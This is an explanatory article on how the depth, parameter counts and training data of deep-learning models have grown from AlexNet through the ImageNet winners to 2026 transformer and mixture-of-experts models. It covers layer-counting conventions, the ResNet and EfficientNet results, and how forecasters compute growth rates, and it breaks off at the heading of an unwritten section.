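# How Deep-Learning Models Have Grown in Depth and Training Data Since AlexNet, and How Forecasters Use the Trends

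## AlexNet, ImageNet and the quantities that forecasters track

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs called neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes down. Accounts of its growth usually start in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most computer vision researchers changed their methods within a year or two. Since then, networks have gained many more layers and been trained on far more data. Forecasters now count the layers, data and computation in new models, fit growth rates to the counts, and project how much computing power and money future models will take. Depth, the number of layers, rose quickly for three years and then stopped tracking the size of models, while data kept growing and became a main input to the forecasts.

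### The basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic organised into layers. An image classifier such as AlexNet takes in an image as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and produces a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sums after a simple adjustment (AlexNet replaces every negative sum with zero). The weights make up most of the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learns, and N is the number of parameters. Training starts with random weights. Software runs some examples through the network, compares the scores with the correct answers, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

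Depth is the number of layers with learned weights that a signal passes through in sequence. Steps without weights don't count, such as pooling, which shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Width is the number of units in a layer, each of which computes a separate sum.

For an image network, a training example is one picture with its label. For a language model the data is text, and the unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Training dataset size, written D, counts each distinct example once, however many times the training run goes back over it. Finally, a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute, written C, is the total FLOP that a training run uses. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip. The two abbreviations look nearly identical in print and people do mix them up.)

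### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The images came from search engines, and several paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked each one by voting. Harder categories needed more votes, so a handful of people might have to agree that a photograph showed a Burmese cat, far more than for a cat of any kind.

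From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of this collection with 1,000 categories. The 2012 version had 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per category. Teams could check their models on another 50,000 images, and the organisers kept back the labels of a further 100,000 for the final test. The best-known earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, was much smaller, with 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010.

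Scale caused a scoring problem. Labelling every object in over a million pictures would have cost too much, so each picture has just one official label. A photo with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way of knowing which of the two the organisers had in mind. Their solution was to allow five guesses:

top-5 error = test images whose official label is missing from the five guesses ÷ all test images

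Blind guessing gives a top-5 error of 99.5%, which one entry received in 2014. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which allows one guess, and a version with milder penalties for near misses such as confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. Top-5 error is much lower than top-1 error for the same network, so it matters which one a source quotes. The contest's classification track ended in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error was by then less than half that of a trained human, which is roughly 5%.

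### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto, describes the winning entry of 2012. The network has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, which means that each slides a set of small filters across the image and applies the same few weights at every position. The last three are fully connected, so every unit has its own weight for every number in the layer before. Multiplying out the published dimensions gives the number of weights in each layer.

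| Layer | Filters or units | Inputs to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37,748,736 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
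| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |
| Total | | | 60,954,656 |

That matches the 60 million parameters that Krizhevsky and colleagues report. The three fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights.

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, consumer graphics chips with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one chip, so the team put half of it on each. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

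The network had some 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.28 million images, or nearly 50 parameters per image, so there was a serious danger that it would memorise the training set instead of learning anything general. The team countered this mainly by training on random crops and mirror images of each picture, which multiplied the number of possible inputs by 2,048, and by using dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time an example goes through. D stays at 1.28 million despite the crops and the roughly 90 passes over the data, because a shifted copy of a photograph contains hardly any new information.

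Sources give different figures for AlexNet's winning error because the team submitted more than one version. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, the best result using only the contest's training data. The team reached 15.3% by adding two networks that had first trained on a full ImageNet release of 15 million images. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. The better comparison with the runner-up is 16.4%, because it keeps the training data the same.

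Krizhevsky and colleagues tested how much depth contributed to AlexNet's accuracy by removing layers. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and they concluded that "the depth really is important for achieving our results". The drop is striking because each convolutional layer holds so few of the network's parameters, no more than 1% by their count (the table gives 1.5% for the largest). But the test doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because removing a layer also removes a good deal of computation. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position in the image, so layers three to five each do between 10% and 21% of the network's multiplications. They don't report results for a network one layer shallower but wide enough to make up for the lost computation, which would be a better test.

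Krizhevsky and colleagues had less direct evidence that more data helped. A single network trained first on the 15 million images and then on the contest set had an error of 16.6%, against 18.2% without the extra images. That network also had one more convolutional layer, so the 1.6-point improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. They were more definite in a prologue and epilogue added for a 2017 reprint. They wrote that networks with many layers had disappointed in the 1980s because researchers had far too little labelled data and computation, and they called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". The original paper also contains a small forecast that the results would improve simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

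### How far AlexNet jumped ahead of the trend

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that AlexNet's improvement was worth 3, 4 or 6 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale for measuring error. The study belongs to a larger search through the history of technology for jumps worth more than ten years of progress, a threshold AlexNet didn't meet on any of the scales.

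The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, then to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won. The 2012 improvement was equal to about 3.9 years of progress at the previous year's rate. One year of progress was due anyway, so AlexNet was about 2.9 years ahead of that trend.

| Scale | Change 2010–2011 | Change 2011–2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
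| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 ÷ error (in %) | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts finds the lower two scales more plausible than the first. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, yet both count as one point on the raw scale.

The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the earlier trend is just a line through two points. AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. A small change in the inputs can therefore greatly change the estimated jump. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 28.2%, the last scale would put AlexNet almost 12 years ahead of the trend, and the study would have reported a jump of more than ten years.

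The contest also changed between years. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the three errors come from somewhat different tests. Comparing results on the 2010 test images avoids this problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on those images and had an error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published result and 28.2% for the 2010 winner. If these results are treated as yearly steps, the same calculation gives a lead of about two and a half to five years. AlexNet therefore seems to have been several years ahead of a very short trend, and these numbers don't support claims that it made decades of progress overnight.

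### Converting between units of growth

Later trends cover many more years and much larger changes, and forecasters state them in three different units. Growth per year is a multiplier, written g, so g = 5 means five times as much each year. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, and OOMs per year count how many factors of ten a quantity gains annually. Doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at a constant rate. All three carry the same information:

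OOMs per year = log₁₀(g)

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ log₁₀(g)

Training compute for frontier language models, those among the largest by training compute when they came out, has grown 5× per year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated on November 5, 2026. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so this is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or about 5.2 months. Epoch AI also lists both figures, and the other trends on the dashboard can be converted in the same way.

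| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |

OOMs are the easiest unit to use over long spans because you can add them instead of multiplying. Epoch AI says that training compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. That is 4 OOMs, which would take 5.7 years at 0.7 OOMs a year, consistent with the time since 2020. Multipliers are easier to picture, but they can make it hard to see how fast a small disagreement grows. If one forecaster expects growth of 4× a year and another expects 5×, their projections differ by a factor of about three after five years.

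### From layers to dollars

Forecasters care about these counts because each one helps determine the next. Depth and width set the number of parameters, N. In a stack of fully connected layers of equal width, each layer has width² weights, so N is roughly depth × width². AlexNet's seventh layer, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, has 16.8 million weights. Doubling the depth of such a stack doubles N, but doubling the width quadruples it, so a model can become far larger without becoming any deeper.

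Parameters and data together determine training compute, since training on each example requires arithmetic with the model's weights. Compute then determines cost, through the price of chips. Growth rates on Epoch AI's dashboard give a rough check on the relationship between compute and cost. If compute grows 5× a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, spending should grow by about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4× a year. Epoch AI puts the growth of training costs at 3.5× a year. The match is closer than we should expect, because the chip figure starts only in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and chips are not the whole cost of a training run.

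## Counting the layers of the ImageNet winners, 2012 to 2017

AlexNet won the 2012 contest with eight layers, and the 2015 winners used networks with up to 152. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the winning error rates up to 2014, when the Google team that wrote it won. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports its Microsoft Research team's winning result for 2015. ImageNet published the official scores for 2016 and 2017.

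| Year | Winning entry | Layers | Parameters in one network | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 61 million | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 8 | not stated | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.8 million | 6.67% |
| 2015 | ResNet | up to 152 | 60 million | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | no single figure | not stated | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | no single figure | not stated | 2.25% |

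All of these entries used only the contest's own training images, so D stayed at about 1.28 million throughout.

The 2013 depth has the weakest support. It comes from a Kaiming He chart reproduced in Georgia Tech's lecture slides *Deeper Deep Learning* (2025). It does fit other published work by Matthew Zeiler, whose company, Clarifai, won that year. His research network with Rob Fergus kept AlexNet's eight layers and mainly changed the first, using 7 × 7 filters instead of 11 × 11.

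ResNet's 152-layer network is 19 times as deep as AlexNet but has about as many parameters. He and colleagues don't give the number, but multiplying out their published layer dimensions yields 60.0 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 61.0 million. ResNet saved parameters mostly in the fully connected layers, which held 96% of AlexNet's weights. It has only one such layer, with 2 million weights. GoogLeNet has far fewer parameters than either network. Szegedy and colleagues write that it has 12 times fewer than AlexNet, but the rows of their table add up to 6.8 million, which is nine times fewer.

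### What counts as a layer

GoogLeNet has 22 layers, or 27 in sources that also count its five pooling steps. Most of the network is nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes in parallel on the same input and joins the results. The longest route through a module crosses two sets of weights, so each module counts as two layers. The nine modules contribute 18 layers, and three convolutional layers at the start and one fully connected layer at the end bring the total to 22. Counting every set of weights separately, including the parallel ones, would give 58, and Szegedy and colleagues put the number of independent building blocks at about 100.

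Any of these counting rules is defensible as long as the same rule applies to every network. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) gives GoogLeNet 27 layers, including pooling layers, but gives AlexNet 8, leaving out its three pooling layers. This mixed count makes GoogLeNet about 3.4 times as deep as AlexNet. The ratio is 2.75 (22 layers to 8) when only layers with weights are counted, and about 2.5 (27 to 11) when pooling layers are included for both.

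The layers of the 2017 winner are hard to count for a different reason: its networks contain small side circuits called squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Each block averages every channel (the output of one filter across the whole image) to a single number, passes these numbers through two small fully connected layers, and uses the result to scale each channel up or down. Those two layers have learned weights, and the signal depends on them. A 152-layer ResNet has 50 places for such a block, so adding them all would raise a literal count to 252. In *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the blocks add depth, but they still name their networks after the layer count of the original. The survey *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) lists one of these networks at 50 layers and leaves the layer count blank for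 another, SENet-154.

The most practical rule is to count the layers with weights along the longest main path from input to output, leaving out side branches that only rescale the signal. This gives the depths of 8, 19, 22 and 152 layers that most researchers quote.

### Runners-up and ensembles

The 19-layer network is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) entered for the University of Oxford and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It came second in classification in 2014, with an error of 7.32% against GoogLeNet's 6.67%, so a table of winners leaves it out, though it was one of the most influential designs of the period. VGG would have a claim to the 2014 row if the table listed the best single network. Kaiming He and colleagues report an error of 7.1% for a version of VGG that its makers improved after the contest, and 7.89% for a single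 GoogLeNet.

Contest teams nearly always combined several networks into an ensemble, which matters more than the choice between 19 and 22 layers. A single GoogLeNet using one crop of each image had an error of 10.07%. Averaging its predictions over 144 crops of each image cut the error to 7.89%, and averaging over seven networks as well cut it to the winning 6.67%. Together, these steps reduced the error by about a third without adding layers, but they required running a network 1,008 times per image.

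ResNet's 3.57% error came from combining six networks of different depths, only two of which had 152 layers. A single 152-layer network had an error of 4.49% on the validation images. The 4.49% is a better measure of what a 152-layer network achieved, since the 3.57% also includes the benefit of averaging.

Kaiming He's chart, "Revolution of Depth", stops at 2015. It shows shallow methods in 2010 and 2011, then networks of 8, 8, 19, 22 and 152 layers. A widely copied later version adds bars for 2016 and 2017, both labeled "152 layers". The official results don't support the 2016 bar. That year's winning team, from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, combined networks from four families (Inception, Inception-ResNet, ResNet and Wide ResNet) and gave no depth for any of them. For 2017, ImageNet lists the winner as an ensemble of several kinds of SENet. The team's summary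 mentions a 152-layer network only to illustrate how fast its training system ran. Hu and colleagues also describe building SENet-154 for the contest, so 152 is close for at least part of the entry. Whoever extended the chart probably carried the 2015 figure forward. It would be more accurate for a dataset to leave both cells empty, or to give the depth of the deepest member and label it that way.

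### Why networks stayed shallow

Before 2014, adding layers often made a network impossible to train. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The gradient for a weight in an early layer is a product with roughly one factor for each later layer. If each factor is 0.5, the product is about 0.004 after eight layers and about one millionth after 20, so the weights in early layers barely change. If each factor is 1.5, the product passes 3,000 after 20 layers, and the weights swing wildly. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

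Two remedies keep the factors near one. The first helps at the start of training. The software draws the starting weights at random from a range that depends on how many inputs each unit has, so that signals neither fade nor blow up as they pass through the network. The second, batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, helps throughout training. It rescales each layer's outputs to a standard average and spread across the batch of images in the current training step. Kaiming He and colleagues considered the gradient problem largely solved by then for networks with tens of layers.

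The 2014 teams did not have batch normalisation. Simonyan and Zisserman first trained an 11-layer network, then used its first four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers to initialise the deeper versions. After submitting their paper, they found that better random starting weights would have made this unnecessary. Szegedy and colleagues attached two small classifiers partway up GoogLeNet to give the lower layers an error signal from nearby, and removed them after training.

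VGG also made depth cheaper by using small 3 × 3 filters in nearly every convolutional layer. Two such layers in a row take in a 5 × 5 patch of the original grid, and three take in a 7 × 7 patch. With C channels going in and out, the costs in weights are:

three 3 × 3 layers: 3 × (3² × C²) = 27C²

one 7 × 7 layer: 7² × C² = 49C²

Three stacked 3×3 convolutional layers in VGG cover the same area as a single 7×7 layer. The single layer would need 81% more weights and would replace negative numbers with zero only once instead of three times. Going from 11 layers to 19 raised VGG's parameter count by just 8%, from 133 million to 144 million.

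Simonyan and Zisserman used the same idea for a fairer test of depth than removing layers from AlexNet. They took a 13-layer network and replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers with one 5 × 5 layer, which left eight layers that covered the same areas. The shallow network's top-1 error was 7% higher. If the widths stayed the same, the shallow network would have had about 15% more convolutional weights, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the result. It would also have done about 18% less arithmetic, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Filter size mattered as well as depth. Of two 16-layer versions, the one with 3 × 3 filters throughout beat the one with 1 × 1 filters in three layers. The error stopped falling at 19 layers.

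### The degradation problem

Normalisation let researchers train much deeper networks, but these often did worse than shallower ones. Kaiming He and colleagues call this the degradation problem. On ImageNet, they trained plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, and a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%.

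The deeper networks did worse even on the images they had trained on, so overfitting, or memorising the training set, can't be the cause of their worse results on new images. A 34-layer network should be able to do at least as well as an 18-layer one on the training data, because it could consist of a copy of the 18-layer network plus extra layers that pass their input along unchanged. The training procedure failed to find a solution that good, even with three times as many training steps.

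Kaiming He and colleagues argue that vanishing gradients were probably not the problem ResNet solved, though many explanations describe it as a cure for them. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, and the gradients they measured were healthy in size. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the question open. According to the Georgia Tech lecture, later work found that gradients in plain networks are less stable and trustworthy, even where they don't vanish.

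### ResNet's shortcut

Their solution was to add a connection that carries a block's input around its layers and adds it to their output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the set of numbers entering a block, F(x) is what the block's two or three layers compute from x, and y is the output passed to the next block. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, whereas in a plain network it has to find weights that reproduce x. If the block should change x slightly, its layers only have to learn that change.

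The addition requires no parameters and almost no computation, so the plain and shortcut versions can have the same depth, width and N. Few experiments on network design isolate a single change this well. The figures are top-1 errors on ImageNet's validation images.

| Design | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the shortcut barely changed the final error, though it sped up early training. At 34 layers it cut the error by 3.5 points, which made the deeper network more accurate than the shallower one.

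He and colleagues built their deepest networks from three-layer blocks instead of two-layer ones. In each block, a 1 × 1 layer reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 layer processes them, and another 1 × 1 layer restores the original number. Fifty of these blocks, plus one layer at the start and one at the end, make 152 layers. Replacing the two-layer blocks in the 34-layer network with three-layer ones produced a 50-layer network but raised computation by only about 6%, from 3.6 to 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image. (A multiply-add is two FLOP, although many vision papers count it as one.) So part of the rise in layer counts came from dividing a similar amount of computation among more layers. The 152-layer network needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, well below the 19.6 billion that the 19-layer VGG needs.

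### Where more layers stopped helping

He and colleagues pushed the design to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10.

| Layers, with shortcuts | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and got its training error below 0.1%, but it did worse on new images than the 110-layer one. This time overfitting is a good explanation, as He and colleagues argue. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the 1,202-layer network had 388 parameters for each image and the 110-layer network had 34. The result shows that, once shortcuts had removed the obstacle to training, the amount of data could become the limit. It doesn't prove that a thousand layers are useless, because the researchers didn't use dropout or other strong protection against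 memorising.

The gains from extra depth were already shrinking on ImageNet, where there was far more data. Going from 50 layers to 101 lowered the top-5 error from 6.71% to 6.05%. Adding another 51 layers lowered it to 5.71%, about half the improvement. *PolyNet* (2017) likewise reports that the gains from extra depth shrink beyond a certain level.

Other design changes could match or beat added depth. Hu and colleagues added their squeeze-and-excitation blocks to a 50-layer ResNet and reached a top-5 error of 6.62%. In the same tests, an ordinary 101-layer ResNet reached 6.52% but used twice the computation. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) describes a 42-layer successor to GoogLeNet, released in the same month as ResNet. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of single networks, the final version of this successor has an error of 5.6%, against 5.5% for the 152-layer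 ResNet. The 101-layer ResNeXt, which splits each block into many parallel paths, has an error of 5.3% in that comparison, against 5.8% for a 200-layer ResNet.

Deeper networks did not always do better in the contest either. In 2016 the ResNeXt team came second with an error rate of 3.03%, using 101-layer networks. A Samsung team with a 205-layer network had an error rate of 3.17%, and a Korean team that relied on 200-layer networks had 3.42%. These comparisons are rougher because the teams had different resources, and Samsung's team said it ran short of time and chips. In 2017 the runner-up removed layers it considered redundant.

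A later result in Hu and colleagues' paper suggests that training data and width could replace depth as sources of progress. The lowest error they list, 2.4%, belongs to a very wide 101-layer ResNeXt that was first trained on about a billion loosely labelled images. SENet-154 reached 3.58% at its best, training on the usual 1.28 million. The ResNeXt was also wider, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement, but depth clearly explains none of it, because the ResNeXt has fewer layers.

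### Two growth rates from the same endpoints

A forecaster who wants a growth rate for depth could take AlexNet's 8 layers in 2012 and ResNet's 152 in 2015:

g = (152 ÷ 8)^(1/3) = 19^(1/3) ≈ 2.7 times a year

Someone who trusts the extended chart has 152 layers in 2017 too. The ratio is still 19, now over five years:

g = 19^(1/5) ≈ 1.8 times a year

Running both rates forward to 2026 shows how little they can be worth.

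| Endpoints | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Implied depth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2015 | 0.43 | 8.5 months | 7.4 million layers |
| 2012 to 2017 | 0.26 | 14 months | 30,000 layers |

The projections differ by a factor of more than 240, and neither is plausible. The faster rate was already too high by 2017. It implied about 1,080 layers that year, but the deepest classifier with a stated depth among the leading entries had 200.

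Depth did not grow steadily at either rate. It didn't change from 2012 to 2013, rose 2.75-fold the next year and 6.9-fold the year after, and then roughly levelled off. The rate of 2.7 depends almost entirely on the 2015 winner. If the 42-layer Inception network were the 2015 endpoint instead, the rate would be 1.7. The rate of 1.8 averages the sharp rise up to 2015 with the levelling off afterwards, and depth did not grow by that factor in any single year.

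There is also no reason to expect the rise to repeat. Shortcut connections removed a particular obstacle to training, and designers quickly used up most of the benefit. By contrast, a team with a bigger budget can buy more computation each year. Depth wasn't even a rough proxy for model size while it was rising. Between AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet of 2015, computation per image grew about 16-fold, from roughly 0.7 to 11.3 billion multiply-adds. A forecaster who inferred model size from depth would have expected 19 times as many parameters, but the number fell slightly.

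## Counting layers in the models that came after

Researchers began to doubt the value of extra depth soon after the 152-layer ResNet won in 2015. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) suspected that ResNet's success came mostly from its shortcut blocks and much less from their number. They built networks with fewer layers and more channels in each. For ImageNet, they took the 50-layer ResNet and doubled the number of channels in the 3 × 3 layer of every block. The errors below are top-1, measured on one crop of each image.

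| Network | Parameters | Error | Time per batch, relative to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 25.6 million | 24.01% | 1.0 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 60.2 million | 22.16% | 2.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 50 layers | 68.9 million | 21.9% | 1.9 |
| Later ResNet, 200 layers | 64.7 million | 21.66% | 3.1 |

The wide network had a third as many layers as the 152-layer one and 14% more parameters, and it performed slightly better. The contrast was greater on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, where a wide 40-layer network had an error of 4.53%, against 4.92% for a thin 1,001-layer network with slightly more parameters. The wide network also trained eight times faster. A graphics chip can compute all the sums in one layer at the same time, but it has to finish that layer before starting the next, so a thin, deep network leaves much of the chip idle.

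Width couldn't replace depth entirely. Tripling the width of an 18-layer ResNet gave it 101.8 million parameters, and its error of 24.06% was still no better than that of the ordinary 50-layer network with a quarter as many. (The two use different kinds of block, so depth may not be the whole explanation.)

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, looked for the best mixture. They noted that a 1,000-layer ResNet was about as accurate as a 101-layer one, and that widening a network or feeding it larger images also brought shrinking gains when done alone. Their recipe scales all three together. For each doubling of computation, it multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and the side of the image by 1.15. Computation rises in proportion to depth but with the square of the other two:

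1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9

That is close to the intended 2. Under this recipe, a hundredfold increase in computation makes a network only about 3.4 times as deep. Tan and Le fitted the three constants on a small network and reused them for large ones, because searching at full size would have taken too much computation, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The recipe still improved ordinary ResNets more than scaling any one dimension did.

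### From layers to blocks

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block has an attention sub-layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each token separately. Each sub-layer has a shortcut around it, like the shortcuts in ResNet. The original transformer had six blocks to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation.

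Developers usually call a block a layer, so their counts aren't comparable with ResNet's. A signal passes through two sets of weights in the attention sub-layer, one that prepares the tokens for comparison and one that recombines the results, and two more in the feed-forward sub-layer. By the longest-path rule for image networks, a block therefore counts as about four layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3, with 96 blocks, would have 384. Google's PaLM has more blocks (118) but fewer layers (236) because it runs the two sub-layers of each block side by side, so each block adds only two layers to the longest path. Blocks are the practical unit for language models because developers report them, but block counts don't belong on the same axis as ResNet's layer counts.

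Block counts also give a simple formula for size. Attention uses four grids of weights, each width × width. The feed-forward sub-layer typically expands the list to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes another 8 × width² weights. Adding these up gives:

parameters ≈ 12 × blocks × width²

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count as 12 × layers × width², plus 2 × vocabulary × width for the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the first term is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion of its 175 billion parameters.

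Two models of the same size can have very different depths:

24 blocks of width 1,024: 12 × 24 × 1,024² ≈ 302 million

96 blocks of width 512: 12 × 96 × 512² ≈ 302 million

Halving the width allows four times the depth with the same number of parameters in the blocks. With a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens, the token tables would add 103 million parameters to the wider model and 51 million to the narrower one, so a fair comparison depends on whether total parameters or only block parameters should match.

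### Block counts from 2017 to 2026

Most of the largest recent models with published designs are mixtures of experts. Each block has many feed-forward sub-layers, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The experts in a block work in parallel, so adding more of them increases N without making the model deeper, and the factor of 12 no longer applies.

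| Model | Year | Blocks | Width | Parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 2017 | 6 + 6 | 512 | 65 million | all |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | all |
| PaLM | 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 540 billion | all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | all |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
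| GLM-4.7 | 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 78 | 6,144 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Depth grew quickly until 2020, though far more slowly than size. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the number of blocks doubled while the number of parameters rose 117-fold. Since then, depth has risen and fallen. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but three fewer blocks. GPT-3 still has more active parameters, but by either measure a forecaster can learn almost nothing about a model's size from its depth. The biggest gaps in these counts are the current flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't publish their models' depth.

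The DeepSeek models are the clearest example of growth without added layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives V4-Pro's size as 1.6 trillion parameters. According to the reference page *DeepSeek V4* (2026), the model keeps V3's 61 blocks and width of 7,168, and all the growth comes from raising the number of experts per block from 256 to 384 and making each expert 1.5 times as wide. The page has no named author, which makes it a weak source for a depth figure, but arithmetic supports the figure. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million weights in total. With 384 experts in each of 61 blocks, that comes to 1.55 trillion, which leaves a plausible number of parameters for the rest of the model.

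Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists the same shape, 61 blocks of width 7,168, and so does *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government programme. These matches are weak evidence that 61 is the best depth, because the designs are hardly independent. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes the Kimi K2 line as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3, and a team that starts from a working design has good reason to keep its depth.

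Some developers have cut depth while adding parameters. Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, the Chinese company z.AI went from 92 blocks to 78 and more than doubled the number of parameters. Raschka assumes that the company wanted faster responses, since a chip can split a wide layer into parallel pieces but has to run the blocks in order. Even within one family, larger models aren't always deeper. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes three models with 6, 26 and 400 billion parameters, which have 56, 32 and 60 blocks respectively. The developers made the smallest one so deep on purpose, after another team had reported that extra depth helped a small model.

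By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 blocks, 52% more than Kimi K2.6 at the same width. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), an outside analysis of the model, gives the same count. Moonshot also changed the shortcuts between blocks in K3, which may matter more than the number of blocks.

### How much the shape matters

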